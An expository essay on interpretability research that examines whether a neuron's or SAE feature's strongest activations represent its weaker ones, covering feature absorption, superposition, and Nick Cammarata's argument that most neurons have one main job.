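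They made two predictions from their synthesized images for the network ResNet-18, but did not test whether other people could predict responses from these images. The image for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the one for "mortarboard" showed a face much less prominently. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people, and would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was present.

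Accuracy on gowns was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. With about 50 pictures in each set, a gap of that size could be chance. The mortarboard result was clearer, with accuracy falling from 92.3% without a face to 70.5% with one. Here a synthesized image helped the researchers find a mistake without searching a dataset for it. However, they chose the examples, and nobody checked whether looking at top photographs would have led to the same predictions. They also acknowledge that their work doesn't resolve the problem raised by deliberately altered networks.

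### Test images below the extreme

The strongest evidence for photographs comes from test images at the ends of the activation range. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made the task harder by choosing less extreme test images, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. Even the first step down is large, since about 13,000 images in a collection of 1.3 million photographs activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile.

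That step was enough to make scores fall steeply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthesized images. Scores fell further at lower percentiles, where the researchers tested only photographs. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict away from them.

The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit's strongest activations had a different cause from its moderate ones, references chosen from the strongest would be a poor guide to the moderate ones. They found that activations formed a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top, and took this as a sign that the unit behaves similarly across its range. This is weak evidence, as the cat-and-car unit shows. Cats and cars activate it over the same range, so its activations could also form a single smooth distribution despite having two causes.

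At every level of difficulty, the references came from the extremes of the activation range. The exemplar view calls for photographs sampled from the whole range, like those Cammarata sorted for the curve detector and the Trump neuron, but none of these experiments gave people such a sample. Borowski and colleagues' result therefore favours photographs over one kind of synthesized image for showing what activates a unit most. It does not show how much better people would predict if they also saw what activates the unit moderately.

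## Whether the strongest activations speak for the rest

When Zimmermann and colleagues chose test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, people who had seen only extreme examples predicted its responses much less accurately. Moderate activations may be harder to judge, or they may mean something different from strong ones. If they do mean something different, a synthesized image and a set of top examples would mislead people in the same way, because both show only what activates the unit strongly.

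### One neuron, three descriptions

A feature's strongest activations depend on which inputs a researcher has collected. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered how much this matters while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model whose last layer represents a sentence by 768 numbers. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model, then read the ten sentences in a collection that most activated a given neuron.

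The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what particular songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event. In novels, the top sentences had characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have had a clear description of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

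Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random draws. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its 768 activation values. This partly explains how a direction can seem to change its meaning. The direction that looked like a boat detector, for example, would look like a flower detector in a collection without boats.

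Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the activations of the top ten sentences from different collections. In 38% of the comparisons, the two ranges overlapped. In the rest, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron less than all ten from the other. If a researcher had merged two such collections, the top ten would have shown only one of the patterns, with the other further down the range.

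Some directions in BERT track the same thing in all four collections of text, but many more do so only within one. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, although chance would produce almost none.

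### How meaning changes down the range

Bricken and colleagues warned that many neurons seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations but turn out to have several at weaker ones. They therefore divided each unit's activation range into eleven equal intervals and had someone judge examples from each interval without knowing whether the unit was a neuron or an SAE feature. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable.

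Even so, the SAE features became less consistent at weaker activations. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text. Of the tokens that barely activate the feature, 25% are Arabic, compared with 98% of those that activate it above 5. A weak activation is still good evidence of Arabic, since 25% is about 190 times the usual rate, but most of the tokens that weakly activate the feature are not Arabic.

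Sometimes a feature seems to change meaning at weaker activations only because the test is flawed. A DNA feature often fired weakly on text that the researchers' automatic check did not recognise as DNA. When they read a sample of these cases, all but two did involve DNA. The check had missed sequences with spaces, for example.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained much larger SAEs, with up to 34 million features, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They had another model rate about 1,000 activations of a feature from 0 (the text was unrelated to the feature's description) to 3 (the description clearly identified the text). The strongest activations of their best-known feature were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Some of its weaker activations were on similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions.

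In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Aizi (2024) looked at how many of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations fell at each level. Aizi pointed out that the bridge is rated irrelevant to a typical text where the feature is active, and compared the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which fits an extreme case but misleads about the ordinary one.

Aizi also objected to showing examples from evenly spaced intervals. Suppose a feature has 1,000 activations between 0 and 10, of which 900 are below 2 and 10 are above 8. Drawing equally from five intervals of equal width would take a fifth of the examples from above 8, where only 1% of the activations lie. Deciles divide the activations into ten groups of equal size, so drawing equally from each would take nine-tenths of the examples from below 2. Both samples cover the whole range, but only the decile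 sample shows what usually activates the feature.

Templeton and colleagues suggested several reasons why weak activations fit the description less well. A weak activation may indicate lower confidence that the concept is present, or that the text is about something related. The SAE may have learned a slightly wrong direction, or overlapping features may interfere. The description may also be slightly wrong.

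How well top examples represent a feature depends on which of these explanations is right. If weak activations mark related things, the feature resembles a human category with typical and less typical members, and its top examples are still a reasonable guide. The Trump neuron's weaker response to Mike Pence fits this account. If weak activations are mostly interference, a description can ignore them. Top examples are seriously misleading only when weaker activations mean something different that the network also uses.

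Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a neuron in the image network ResNet-50 whose strongest activations may not represent the rest. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker activations come largely from dogs and similar animals. Earlier methods describe only the strongest activations, so their descriptions include snow but leave out the animals. Neuron 140, in the same layer, responds to birds throughout its activation range, although the kind of bird changes with the strength of the activation.

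### Descriptions drawn from the whole range

One remedy is to write descriptions from a wider sample. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, EleutherAI gave a language model 40 activating texts for each SAE feature, chosen from the strongest activations, at random, or evenly across deciles of activation strength. It tested the descriptions of more than 500 features, using 100 texts that activated each feature (ten from each decile) and 100 that did not.

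Descriptions written from top examples were more specific and better at ruling out texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that did. All the descriptions worked less well on weak activations, and those written from top examples got worse fastest. Many evaluations use little besides top examples, and a test that used only those would have hidden this problem. Wider sampling sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be informative. For the bridge feature, "the Golden Gate Bridge" would miss most of the texts that activate it, while "places and structures" would fit many texts that don't.

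Oikarinen and Weng tried to avoid this trade-off by giving each concept its own weight. Their description of neuron 136 begins

activation ≈ 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

where each word stands for the probability that the image shows that thing. A computer fits the weights to the neuron's whole range, so smaller weights can account for weaker responses. In ResNet-50, the best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. When the researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, however, the descriptions scored only 0.07. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always predicting the average would score 0. Covering the whole range improved the descriptions, but they were still far from complete.

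The audit in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron descriptions on inputs beyond those that activated the neurons most strongly. The descriptions had a recall of 0.50, meaning they covered only half of the test cases in which the neuron fired. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Among these neurons, OpenAI's scores were almost unrelated to accuracy in the audit.

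The audit counted any activation above zero, so some of the cases the descriptions missed may be weak activations with little effect. Weak activations can't explain the error on "Thursday", where the description predicts an activation and none occurs.

### Silence where the description predicts a response

A collection of activating inputs can't reveal this kind of error, however evenly a researcher samples it, because the neuron doesn't activate on "Thursday". The researcher has to find inputs that ought to activate the neuron and check whether they do. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, did this for SAE features without relying on written descriptions, which might be wrong. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity, which they defined as the share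 of the new texts that activated it.

The study started with 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough to study and still fired when most of the surrounding text was missing. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

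To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people some of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating texts and unrelated ones. People judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts. The excluded features may behave worse, since the selection probably favoured simple features. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew larger.

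Feature absorption is one reason a feature may not fire on an input that fits its description. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it using a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. In an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, one feature fires on most words that start with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A separate feature for "short" fires instead.

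The penalty on total activation rewards this arrangement, just as it rewards splitting a base64 feature. Suppose the network represents "short" as s + t, where s is a direction shared by words that start with S, t is specific to "short", and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. The SAE can reproduce "short" perfectly in two ways:

| Features active on "short" | Total activation |
|---|---|
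| "Starts with S" at 1, and t at 1 | 2 |
| One "short" feature that points along s + t | 1.41 |

The "starts with S" feature remains in the dictionary because it is useful for many other words, but it learns to stay off for "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's version of the broader feature stayed off in cases where the narrower one was present.

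They also checked that the "short" feature had taken over the information about S. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they removed the S direction from that feature, switching it off had no noticeable effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the size of the SAE or the number of features active at once did not solve the problem. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall when few features were active, and the reverse when many were. None of the SAEs matched a simple classifier trained on labelled words. Bricken and colleagues had noticed something similar in their Arabic feature, which does not fire on the prefix "al-" in exactly the places where another Arabic feature does.

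The top examples of the "starts with S" feature would all be words that start with S, and so would a random sample of its weaker activations. Someone would have to test the word "short" to discover that the feature doesn't fire on it.

### How much weak activations matter

Some researchers accept that top examples describe weak activations badly but argue that this does little harm. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little. They report that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE much less accurate. Bricken and colleagues add that in their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so strong activations matter most. For larger networks, they have only an informal argument. Tigges and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They zeroed 92.2% of the neurons in the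 chosen experts, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

But small effects can add up. If a neuron has 100 activations of 10 and 10,000 activations of 0.5, the strong ones total 1,000 and the weak ones 5,000. Oikarinen and Weng measured the balance in ResNet-50 by switching off each neuron and recording how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a test set. For each neuron they then calculated

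share of effect = total change on the images that activate it most / total change on all images

| Images included, strongest first | Share of effect, average neuron | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

An image in the top 0.2% has about seven or eight times the average effect, so strong activations matter more individually. But these images are so rare that a description of them covers hardly any of what the neuron does. The measurement may exaggerate the importance of weak activations because it counts every change as positive, so small changes that help the network on one image and hurt it on another add up instead of cancelling out.

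These results conflict less than they seem to with the experiment on zeroing neurons, because Oikarinen and Weng ranked images for a single neuron, while Tigges and colleagues ranked neurons for a single token. An activation of 2 might be weak for a neuron that sometimes reaches 20 and still be among the strongest on a token where most neurons are nearly inactive. Zeroing the weakest neurons on each token would then leave that activation in place, even though the neuron's top examples give no information about it.

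Weak activations might also matter in combination. A commenter on Aizi's post suggested that a model could represent a mistake in code, or deception, through the weak activations of several features at once. The commenter acknowledged that Templeton and colleagues have evidence against this for mistakes in code. When they set one code-error feature to a strongly negative value, the model read a program with a bug and predicted the output of the corrected program. Changing a single feature was enough to change the behaviour, but there is no comparable result for most features.

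### The count behind the share

Tigges and colleagues tested only one model. In November 2026, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the study found the smallest share of neurons that could stay active on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold:

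| Family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports the claim that most activations on a token can be removed, but the rising count matters more for describing those that remain. A full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one token would involve 286,000 neurons. Many of them may be responding well below their own maximum, though this measurement doesn't show how far below.

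The study also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

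### What an average loss can hide

Both experiments allowed loss to rise by 2.9% on average. A language model's loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The 2.9% is an average over many tokens, so we can't tell from it whether the increase is spread evenly or concentrated in a few tokens.

Suppose a model's average loss is 2, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058. Suppose also that removing the weak activations leaves most predictions unchanged but ruins one in 10,000, where the probability of the right token falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. The loss on that token rises by about 7, which raises the average by 7 / 10,000 = 0.0007. A rise of 0.058 would allow about eighty times as many failures of this size. If the ruined token decides whether the model refuses a dangerous request, an important change in its behavior barely affects the average.

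The main SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained recovered 79% of the benefit that the model's predictions get from the layer it described, and a much larger one recovered 94.5%. They warned that such percentages could be misleading because they expected a long tail of rare features, with more and more features needed to explain each remaining part of the loss.

Scores for individual descriptions have the same weakness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five top examples and five random texts. If "2001" appears in one text in 10,000, the five random texts have only about a 0.05% chance of including it. The description would almost certainly get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong. The audit instead generated test sentences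 from the description, so about half of them would contain "2001". This method works for rare inputs that the description mentions, but it can't find rare inputs that activate the neuron and that the description omits.

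## Whether polysemantic units mix unrelated things

Sampling a unit's whole activation range shows which inputs activate it, but not whether those inputs have anything in common. If they form a family, a researcher may be able to recover a prototype that explains why they occur together, but if they are unrelated, a description can only list them. For several years most of the field believed that many neurons mix unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the case for this view, argued that it was a mistake.

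### The original cat-and-car neuron

The cat-and-car example comes from neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They denied that these share some subtle feature, because activation maximization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* repeats that, as far as anyone can tell, no common property explains the response.

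This conclusion rested on less evidence than the same paper gave for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments for those, which drew on photographs, drawings and the network's weights as well as activation maximization.

Olah and colleagues regarded polysemantic neurons as a serious obstacle to tracing circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that researchers can't study separately. Their paper also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons that detect dogs. They called this superposition.

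### Five directions in a plane

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks that had to compress several features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. In one experiment, a network compressed five equally important features into two numbers. When each feature was active only 5% of the time, the network arranged the five features' directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

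Suppose that each direction has length 1 and that one feature is active at a strength of 1. To read any feature, the network takes the dot product with that feature's direction, which here equals the cosine of the angle between the two:

| Feature being read | Angle from the active feature | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| The active feature | 0° | 1 |
| Its two neighbours | 72° | 0.31 |
| The other two | 144° | −0.81 |

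The neighbours are absent, but each seems to be present at 0.31. This false signal is called interference. ReLU removes the negative values, and the network can remove the 0.31 as well by subtracting a constant and making its vectors longer to compensate:

reading = max(0, 1.447 × sum of cosines − 0.447)

The sum runs over all active features. When only one feature is active, its reading is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and its neighbours' readings are 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0. The network recovers all five features perfectly from two numbers.

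The method fails when two features that aren't neighbours are active together. Each then has a sum of 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which gives a reading of zero. The feature between them has a sum of 0.618 and a reading of 0.45. The output misses both features that are present and shows one that is absent. If features occur independently 5% of the time, about 2.3% of inputs contain two or more of the five. If they occur 1% of the time, only 0.1% of inputs do, so superposition causes few errors when features are rare.

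Arranging five features as a regular pentagon in a plane would make neurons polysemantic. Suppose the plane's horizontal axis is a neuron and the first feature lies along it. The neuron's values for the five features are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds positively to three of them, whatever they mean. Rotating the pentagon could change which features those are. The neuron's exemplars would have no shared prototype, because they would be grouped only by the directions of their features.

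Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as representing more features than a layer has dimensions. In a layer with two neurons, two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit without interfering, but each feature affects both neurons. The neurons are polysemantic only because the features don't line up with the axes.

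### Cammarata's case that the examples were misread

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that both famous examples from *Zoom In* were errors. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined them. For neuron 4e:55, the team constrained activation maximization to stay close to how real images activate the neuron. They also looked at what suppresses the neuron most, which the earlier work had neglected.

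They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. If this is right, the neuron has a prototype after all, and the whiskers and shiny metal in the older pictures were details the search had added.

The suppressing images help show what the neuron measures, although ReLU replaces its negative values with zero before they reach later layers. A stronger test would be to measure its response to drawings of plain V shapes with no fur or metal, as researchers did with curves, and to cat faces with rounded outlines. A V-shape account also has to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs, as Olah and colleagues reported.

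The second example was the car feature that seemed to be located among dog neurons. According to 高, the team traced the circuit, switched off parts of it, and found that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides, as many dogs and cars do. Synthesized images had shown only dogs because the training photographs include far more dogs than cars. Later layers send the "facing forward" signal to separate circuits for recognising cars and dogs.

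For this to be superposition, a later part of the network would have to recover the car signal from that particular combination of dog neurons. Cammarata says that nothing does, and knows of no other published circuit with the required form. This removes the original example of superposition but does not by itself refute the hypothesis.

### Giving a network less room

Cammarata also trained new image networks, changing the architecture but keeping the same training data and model size. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of the new networks were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the earlier result to architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, made worse by weak tools for studying them.

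Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons covered particular kinds. This differs from the prediction of superposition, that a network with too few neurons should start to combine unrelated features.

The most extreme test used layer 3b of InceptionV1, which contains the curve detectors. The layer has no residual stream, so information can't bypass it. Cammarata cut its 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten were interpretable but broader than before. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to various kinds of circle.

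This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always produce arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because the toy networks behaved similarly when features were common. They gave each of the most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. Superposition appeared only as features became rare. Curves and circles are common in photographs, so superposition is less likely in a layer that detects them. Rarer features, such as those for particular people or phrases, would be a harder test.

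### What the 90% counts

For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They count neuron poles, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately:

| Finding | Estimated share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

The 90% figure is for poles, and each neuron has two, so it doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have a single meaning. If one pole promotes sports words and the other promotes legal terms, each pole has one main function, but the neuron has two. If poles were independent, both poles would have one main function in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons.

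Counting poles separately is still reasonable for gated neurons, because positive and negative contributions push the residual stream in opposite directions and a later layer can distinguish them. The cat-and-car unit is a harder case because it outputs the same positive number for both cats and cars.

The estimate is far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, the project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But that project scored how well a description predicted a neuron's activations, while the new audits assess how many functions a pole has. Better tools, different models and a different question contribute to the gap, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

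The audits also depend on tools that can make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One neuron in the essay responds to the *Titanic* and seemed to have unrelated functions as well. In many of those seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding words. A description based on the neuron's output would have been more likely to reveal the connection. Shone and Dunlap, who read outputs, found two unrelated concepts in a single contribution in about 1% of cases or fewer.

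### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixture results from "recursive generalization". A neuron starts by responding to one pattern, then extends to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The result is a family resemblance of the kind that Rosch and Mervis found in everyday categories. Each step keeps something from the one before, but the two ends need not share anything. Their scoring method, which counts how many members have each of an item's properties, gives the following:

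| Text | Contains "iy" | Means doing a job oneself | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "iy" | yes | no | 2 |
| "diy" | yes | yes | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| "do it yourself" | no | yes | 2 |

"Diy" scores highest because it shares something with both "iy" and "do it yourself". It is a prototype in the psychologist's sense and explains why the other two belong together. But it is not the pattern the neuron started with, and it may not be the input that activates the neuron most. Someone who saw only the other two would have good reason to call the neuron polysemantic.

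A longer chain may have no useful centre. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things through their colour, to balls through their shape, to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Every step makes sense, but an average of yellow objects, dogs and broccoli would describe none of them. A reader would need the whole tree, or at least one example from each branch.

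The explanation is also hard to refute, because people can connect almost any two ideas after the fact. If each idea is closely related to 20 others, with little overlap, three steps lead to about 8,000 ideas and four steps to about 160,000. A patient researcher, or a language model told to look for a connection, will often find one even when the network combined two things by accident.

The order of events during training provides a better test. If recursive generalization is correct, the neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and the middle links of the chain should generally appear before the ends. Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training and reports this pattern everywhere he has looked, including in a retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, where the least legible neurons spread to inputs close to those they already responded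 to. These are one researcher's observations. A firmer test would be to predict from an early stage of training what a neuron will respond to next, then check the prediction at a later stage.

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that polysemantic features carry over between models with different architectures and training, so the groupings are not random. This fits Cammarata's account better than the idea that each network tangles features together in its own way. However, Gong and colleagues describe the associations behind these groupings as not fully intelligible, so they didn't find a neat family in each case. The finding is also compatible with superposition, which doesn't require random groupings. Elhage and colleagues expected features that occur together, or that avoid each other, to affect how a network arranges its directions. Models trained on similar text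 could then end up with similar mixtures.

### The critics

*MIT Technology Review* asked other researchers about the essay, and *Media Monitor* summarises their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

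Potts's criticism fits the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis, better than it fits the whole programme. Three weeks after these replies, Tigges and colleagues published their measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The measurements support the claim that most neurons in that model have one dominant mode, but they don't verify the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, so any two layers have more than 200 million pairs of neurons between them that might affect each other. Labeling every neuron correctly would leave nearly all of those relations unexplained. Cammarata partly accepts this, and told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

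Other researchers still treat mixture as normal. *NeuronScope*, from January 2026, assumes that polysemantic neurons are widespread in language models. Turner and colleagues wrote in August that each neuron contributes to several features of a computation, depending on the context.

### Superposition between the layers

The two sides may be partly talking about different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer near its full capacity probably has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. (MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is the name for the part of each layer that contains the neurons.)

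One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so if most neurons carry different information, their output vectors must overlap.

Another reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, far below the pentagon's 0.31. With 100 features active at a strength of 1, these overlaps add up to a typical error of about 0.16. If each of 32 layers added an independent error of that size and nothing removed it, the total would be about 0.88, almost as large as the signal from an active feature.

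A network could remove such errors along the way, as the subtraction of 0.447 did in the pentagon. Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile, but *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) suggests otherwise. In theory, a network that computes in superposition should correct errors in a way that treats feature directions differently from other directions. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activity in the residual stream and found that models are robust to small disturbances. They interpret their results as evidence for the predicted correction. This weakens one of Linsefors's reasons, though a network might also use error correction to clean up what it reads from a crowded residual stream, without any superposition in its neurons.

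Her last reason is that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* used a weight-based method and found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Under superposition, one would expect more components than neurons.

If Linsefors is right, most neurons could have one job, as Cammarata claims, while the network still packs its features tightly, as supporters of superposition claim. But interpretable neurons would not make the whole network easy to read. Turner and colleagues point out that even with a perfect set of features, the connections between those features would still have to pass through the narrow residual stream and interfere there.

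### Whether sparse autoencoders remove the mixture

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because they believed individual neurons mix concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this mixing SAEs remove in two language models, using texts with labels such as parts of speech or news topics.

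Overlap here is the number of units that are among the 80 with the highest average activation for every label, divided by the number that are among the top 80 for at least one. With four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the original model and 18% in an SAE with about 16,000 features. A larger SAE had less overlap. By this measure, the SAEs removed about half of the mixing. Some of the remaining overlap may come from units that are highly active on nearly all text, which would be in the top 80 for every label without having several meanings.

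A second measure asks whether a unit's activation shows which label an input has. It compares the entropy of all the activations together with the average entropy within each label:

separability = √(entropy of the mixture − average entropy within labels) / √(log₂ of the number of labels)

Suppose there are two labels, noun and verb, and activations are either low or high. If nouns always give a high activation and verbs a low one, the mixture has an entropy of 1 and each label has an entropy of 0, so separability is 1. If nouns give a high activation 75% of the time and verbs 25%, each label has an entropy of 0.81, and separability falls to √0.19, or 0.43. If both labels give the same pattern, separability is 0.

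| Labels | Original model | SAE, about 16,000 features | SAE, about 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The SAEs did better on every set of texts, but the score doesn't quite measure whether a unit has one meaning. A unit whose activation was always 2 for cats and 5 for cars would score 1, although it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues also gave a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all came from one label. A feature that fired only once would therefore score 1, and larger dictionaries tend to have more features that rarely fire.

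They then tried to remove one concept from a model while leaving the others intact. When they weakened units only at activation levels typical of the concept, their method worked better on SAE features than on the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the units off completely, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40. SAEs therefore had an advantage only when the method used the strength of each activation, and that strength would hardly matter if every feature had a single meaning.

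These results don't settle the disagreement between Cammarata and his critics, because the "neurons" in this study are the individual numbers of a layer's hidden state. If they come from the residual stream, even Linsefors would expect them to be mixed. Arora and colleagues found that the choice of which numbers to treat as neurons had affected comparisons between neurons and SAEs. Earlier work often measured the MLP's output, which adds the neurons' vectors together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits that decide whether a verb is singular or plural became about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better way to estimate each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and SAEs no longer had an advantage. This shows that neurons are efficient units for describing a circuit, but the neurons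 in a small circuit can still have several meanings.

The evidence from image networks conflicts. Gorton found that SAEs could split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's early layers into parts with more consistent meanings. But 高 reports that in Cammarata's experiments, SAE features responded to a several times broader range of inputs than the neurons did. Both findings could hold, because a feature can be broad and consistent, like one for all curves, or narrow and mixed.

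### How the rules change the result

Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as "one thing". The *Titanic* neuron, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose that a neuron like it has 1,000 activations, distributed as follows:

| Activation | *Titanic* | Other ships | Steam engines |
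|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 to 8 | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The share that belongs to the neuron's main job then depends on both choices:

| Definition of the job | Activations above 8 | Activations above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* | 95% | 50% |
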